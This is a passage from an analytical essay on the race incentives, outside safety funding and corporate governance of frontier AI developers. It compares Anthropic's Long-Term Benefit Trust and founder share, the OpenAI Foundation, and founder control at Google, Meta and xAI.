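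However, neither could count on this in advance. On 19 August, Constantin reported Anthropic's view that it did not need to slow down, and by 2 September Anthropic had disclosed a pause of several weeks. A rival that relied on public statements would have learnt of the pause late. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a long delay in finding out makes it more tempting to speed up.

OpenAI later gave up a product launch as well. Reuters, following the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model fell short in alignment tests. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so it may have lost about a month of sales of a better model while it was trying to win business customers from Anthropic.

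Turning customers away also costs money. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that 5 to 7 per cent of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found were breaking its usage policies. That would be $0.8 billion to $1.1 billion of its first-half revenue. A developer that enforced its policies perfectly would have lost that revenue, though some of those customers may have broken rules that have little to do with safety.

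None of these decisions proves that a company puts safety before profit, because an agent that attacks other companies is bad for business and both developers were preparing to sell shares to the public. Nolan suggests that they had begun to compete to look more attentive to safety, while trying not to slow down so much that they lost customers. The pauses also came after the damage. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called them a good first step but told Nolan that the industry needs predictable slowdowns that others can verify, and that serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing.

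In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew a commitment from its 2023 safety policy to pause whenever its models outgrew its ability to make them safe, whatever its rivals did. Six months later, it did something close to what it had originally promised. OpenAI, by Fortune's account, broke a promise it had made. This suggests that published commitments are a poor guide to what either company will do under pressure. They are still useful because outsiders can point to a broken promise, whereas they can hardly complain that a company didn't pause if it never promised to.

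### Money from outside the companies

Donors and governments pay for some of the safety work that developers have little reason to do, but the sums are small by the industry's standards. The British government gave £100 million in 2023 to the body that became the AI Security Institute, which launched a £15 million fund for alignment research in July 2025. The US Congress provided $10 million for an American counterpart in 2024. Early in 2025 Open Philanthropy, then the largest private funder of AI safety research, offered about $40 million for technical projects. These budgets have probably grown since, but Anthropic's compute bill averaged $108 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, so Open Philanthropy's $40 million would have covered about nine hours.

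The comparison makes the companies look somewhat better than they should, because most of their compute has nothing to do with safety. Also, only outside money can pay for researchers who will keep their jobs if they find that a developer's model is dangerous, though these researchers often lack access to the newest models.

AI wealth could soon make philanthropy much larger. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced a fund that would receive 5 per cent of the company's shares, if stockholders approved. The board may add 2 per cent for every 50 per cent rise in the company's value above a baseline. Anthropic went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, at which 5 per cent is worth $75 billion. Spending 1 per cent of that a year would come to $750 million, nearly nineteen times what Open Philanthropy offered in 2025.

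Anthropic's examples of what the fund could pay for are large donations to charities and direct payments to particular groups of people, perhaps including workers who lose out to AI. Anthropic does not describe it as a safety fund, and keeps safety research inside the company because that work has commercial value as well as public benefit. The fund is a wholly owned subsidiary, so Anthropic will control its spending, although the company has ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political donations.

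Like the windfall clause, the fund would have Anthropic give away a larger share as the company became more valuable. But only Anthropic has to give anything, and its rivals gain nothing if it wins unless they value the same causes. The fund should therefore have little effect on how fast any of them race.

Outside research may become less independent if much of the money for AI safety comes from people who own shares in AI companies. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports that people already distrust some outside evaluators because these evaluators have close ties to the industry and share its investors and donors. A charity funded by Anthropic shares would lose money if it published a finding that lowered their price. Government funding avoids this conflict, but officials who want their country to win the AI race have a different conflict of interest.

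### Who decides at Anthropic

At Anthropic, the power to approve a pause or a budget lies with the Long-Term Benefit Trust and the company's seven founders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the trust elects and can remove a majority of the company's directors. Its trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the company looks for people with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. On most other questions that shareholders decide, including the choice of the remaining directors, a single share held by a company that the founders own carries 50.1 per cent of the vote. People who bought shares in November 2026 therefore cannot outvote the founders, even if they all vote together.

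If the chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to release a model that the Trust's directors thought unsafe, they could outvote him on the board, where the founders' share would not help him. But Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees can overrule the Trust if they act together. The Trust can therefore check the founders only while at least some employees support it.

Mowshowitz also thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. He expects it to run the company once enough founders have left. Fortune reports that the founders lose their special vote when fewer than three of them have remained in their holding company for 90 days.

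Each founder has also pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares, according to Fortune. They can do so without losing control, because their votes come from a share with no economic value. A founder who has $20 billion in shares and gives away $16 billion would personally lose $2 billion, instead of $10 billion, if a long delay halved the share price. This should make caution easier, but founders who care about what their donations will pay for still want the price to rise, and may want it more if they think the cause is urgent.

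Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated purpose. Anthropic's purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This gives directors a good defence if shareholders sue them for choosing safety over profit. But it does little to stop directors from choosing profit over safety, because Delaware law lets only shareholders sue to enforce the balance, and most of the people an accident would hurt own no shares.

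The filing's statements to investors about safety are less bold than some of Anthropic's public statements. Mowshowitz finds that it plays down both the danger from AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices to reduce it, so as to sound like a normal company. Its risk section still runs to about 94 pages and includes a warning that employees who joined because of safety might leave if they think the company no longer lives up to its values. That risk gives even an investor who cares only about profit a reason to tolerate some spending on safety.

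Anthropic also assesses itself once a year. In the foreword to its *Public Benefit Report* (2026), its president, Daniela Amodei, writes that she would not expect anyone to take the company's progress on faith. The Trust adds a commentary at the end of the report, but Anthropic defines success.

### Who decides at OpenAI

At OpenAI the equivalent of the Trust is a charity, the OpenAI Foundation. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the foundation received about 26 per cent of the shares, then worth around $130 billion. The same percentage would be worth $325 billion at the $1.25 trillion valuation of November 2026, though sales of new shares since the restructuring will have reduced the foundation's stake. The foundation appoints all the company's directors and can remove them, and its safety and security committee can order the company to hold back a model. The attorneys general of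 California and Delaware, who could have challenged the restructuring, obtained a promise that directors would consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding questions of safety.

The OpenAI Foundation has more formal power than Anthropic's Trust, because it chooses every director and no founder holds a special share. But it also has a conflict of interest that the Trust does not, because it owns 26 per cent of OpenAI. If a delay takes 10 per cent off OpenAI's value, the foundation loses $32.5 billion that it could have spent on medical research or other good works. In the terms of the race models, this stake gives the foundation a lot to lose in a disaster, but it also makes the foundation much richer if OpenAI wins. The boards of the foundation and the company also began with nearly the same members, so the people who supervised the company were largely the people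 who ran it.

OpenAI's history shows that a board can hardly use its power to dismiss a chief executive if the employees can take the company's value elsewhere. In November 2023 the charity's board, which then had full legal control of OpenAI, dismissed Sam Altman for not being candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered them jobs, and Altman was back within five days. Most of the directors who had voted against him then left the board. The directors had not accused him of a particular safety failure, so the case does not show that the staff preferred profit to safety.

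The same thing could happen to the Trust's directors at Anthropic. Anthropic's employees may be more likely to favor caution if the warning to investors is right about why they joined, but many now hold shares that would fall in value after a long pause.

### Google, Meta and xAI

Like the founders of Anthropic and OpenAI, the founders of other AI companies want control. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold just over half the votes at Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and Mark Zuckerberg holds about three-fifths at Meta. Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which now includes xAI. DeepMind spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021. xAI gave up its status as a public benefit corporation in 2024.

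| Developer | Who chooses the directors | Who could stop a release against the chief executive's wishes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The Trust chooses most; the founders largely decide the rest | The Trust's directors, unless founders and employees combine against them |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | The foundation's board and its safety committee |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's shareholders, among whom Page and Brin have a majority | Alphabet's management and board |
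| Meta | Shareholders, among whom Zuckerberg has a majority | Hardly anyone, since he is also chief executive |
| xAI | SpaceX's shareholders, whom Musk controls | Hardly anyone, for the same reason |

By this test Anthropic and OpenAI have more safeguards than the other three. Ranking the companies by how much they stand to gain from leading in AI gives a different order. Google and Meta earn very large profits from advertising whether or not they lead, so they have more to lose from a catastrophe and less need to win than a company that depends on its next model. If incentives matter more than governance, Google should be the most careful of the five. A figure for Google's safety work, measured over the same kind of compute as Anthropic's, would help test this prediction.

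### Should a few people decide?

Defenders of founder control can argue that ordinary shareholders would probably favor growth. Mills reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling up AI over five years, and argues that frontier developers will have to outpace their competitors to earn a profit on that spending. Fund managers who had invested for growth might vote out a chief executive who paused training, but they can't do so at Anthropic.

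Anthropic appears to have used this freedom. Its filing lists a legal fight with the US Department of War among the risks to the business. The dispute began after Anthropic refused to let the department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a generally critical assessment, credits the company with bold and costly stands and a relatively strong safety culture, though Mowshowitz still thinks that culture is inadequate.

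The founders control the votes and can ignore any one shareholder, but they still need to raise money because Anthropic has promised its suppliers far more than it earns. If investors expected a long pause, they would sell, the share price would fall, and raising the next $50 billion would become much more expensive.

The same control also protects bad decisions. If the founders come to believe that the world is safer with Anthropic in front, neither shareholders nor the public can stop them from racing. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a long post on the forum LessWrong, CA23 (2026) argues that they are doing this. In this account, Anthropic plans to reach the most capable AI it can still control as fast as possible, then pause and use its lead for alignment research. CA23 doubts that the lead will be longer than a month, in which case years of racing would gain only a few weeks for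 careful work.

CA23 also gives two arguments for the strategy: commercial success gives Anthropic influence over policy, and its example has probably improved safety practices at some competitors. Both effects are plausible, and a company that had stopped building frontier models could have neither. But almost any amount of racing can be justified this way, and the people who judge whether it is justified own the company.

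In November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web, the statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also object that Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment in February. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, and the organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

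The first charge describes Anthropic's plans fairly, since its own filing presents automated AI research as essential to the business. It also applies to OpenAI, which is trying to automate research too. On the second charge, Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that slowing down works only if the whole industry does it. Gan's race model only partly supports this position, because one developer's restraint still helps, though far less than a common rule. The argument is therefore a better reason to campaign for a common rule than to abandon a unilateral promise.

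Outsiders could judge such disputes better if they could see what happens inside the companies. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. An early test of how open this will be came in November, when the evaluation group METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The study states its main conclusions about risk freely, but adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

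Anthropic said the redactions were meant to avoid helping other developers move faster. That is a good reason, since publishing the details might have sped up the race. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions were made and whether its findings depended on them, but readers still have to trust its judgement of evidence they cannot see. Companies can't show their secrets to rivals, but a government inspector with access to every developer could at least compare them.
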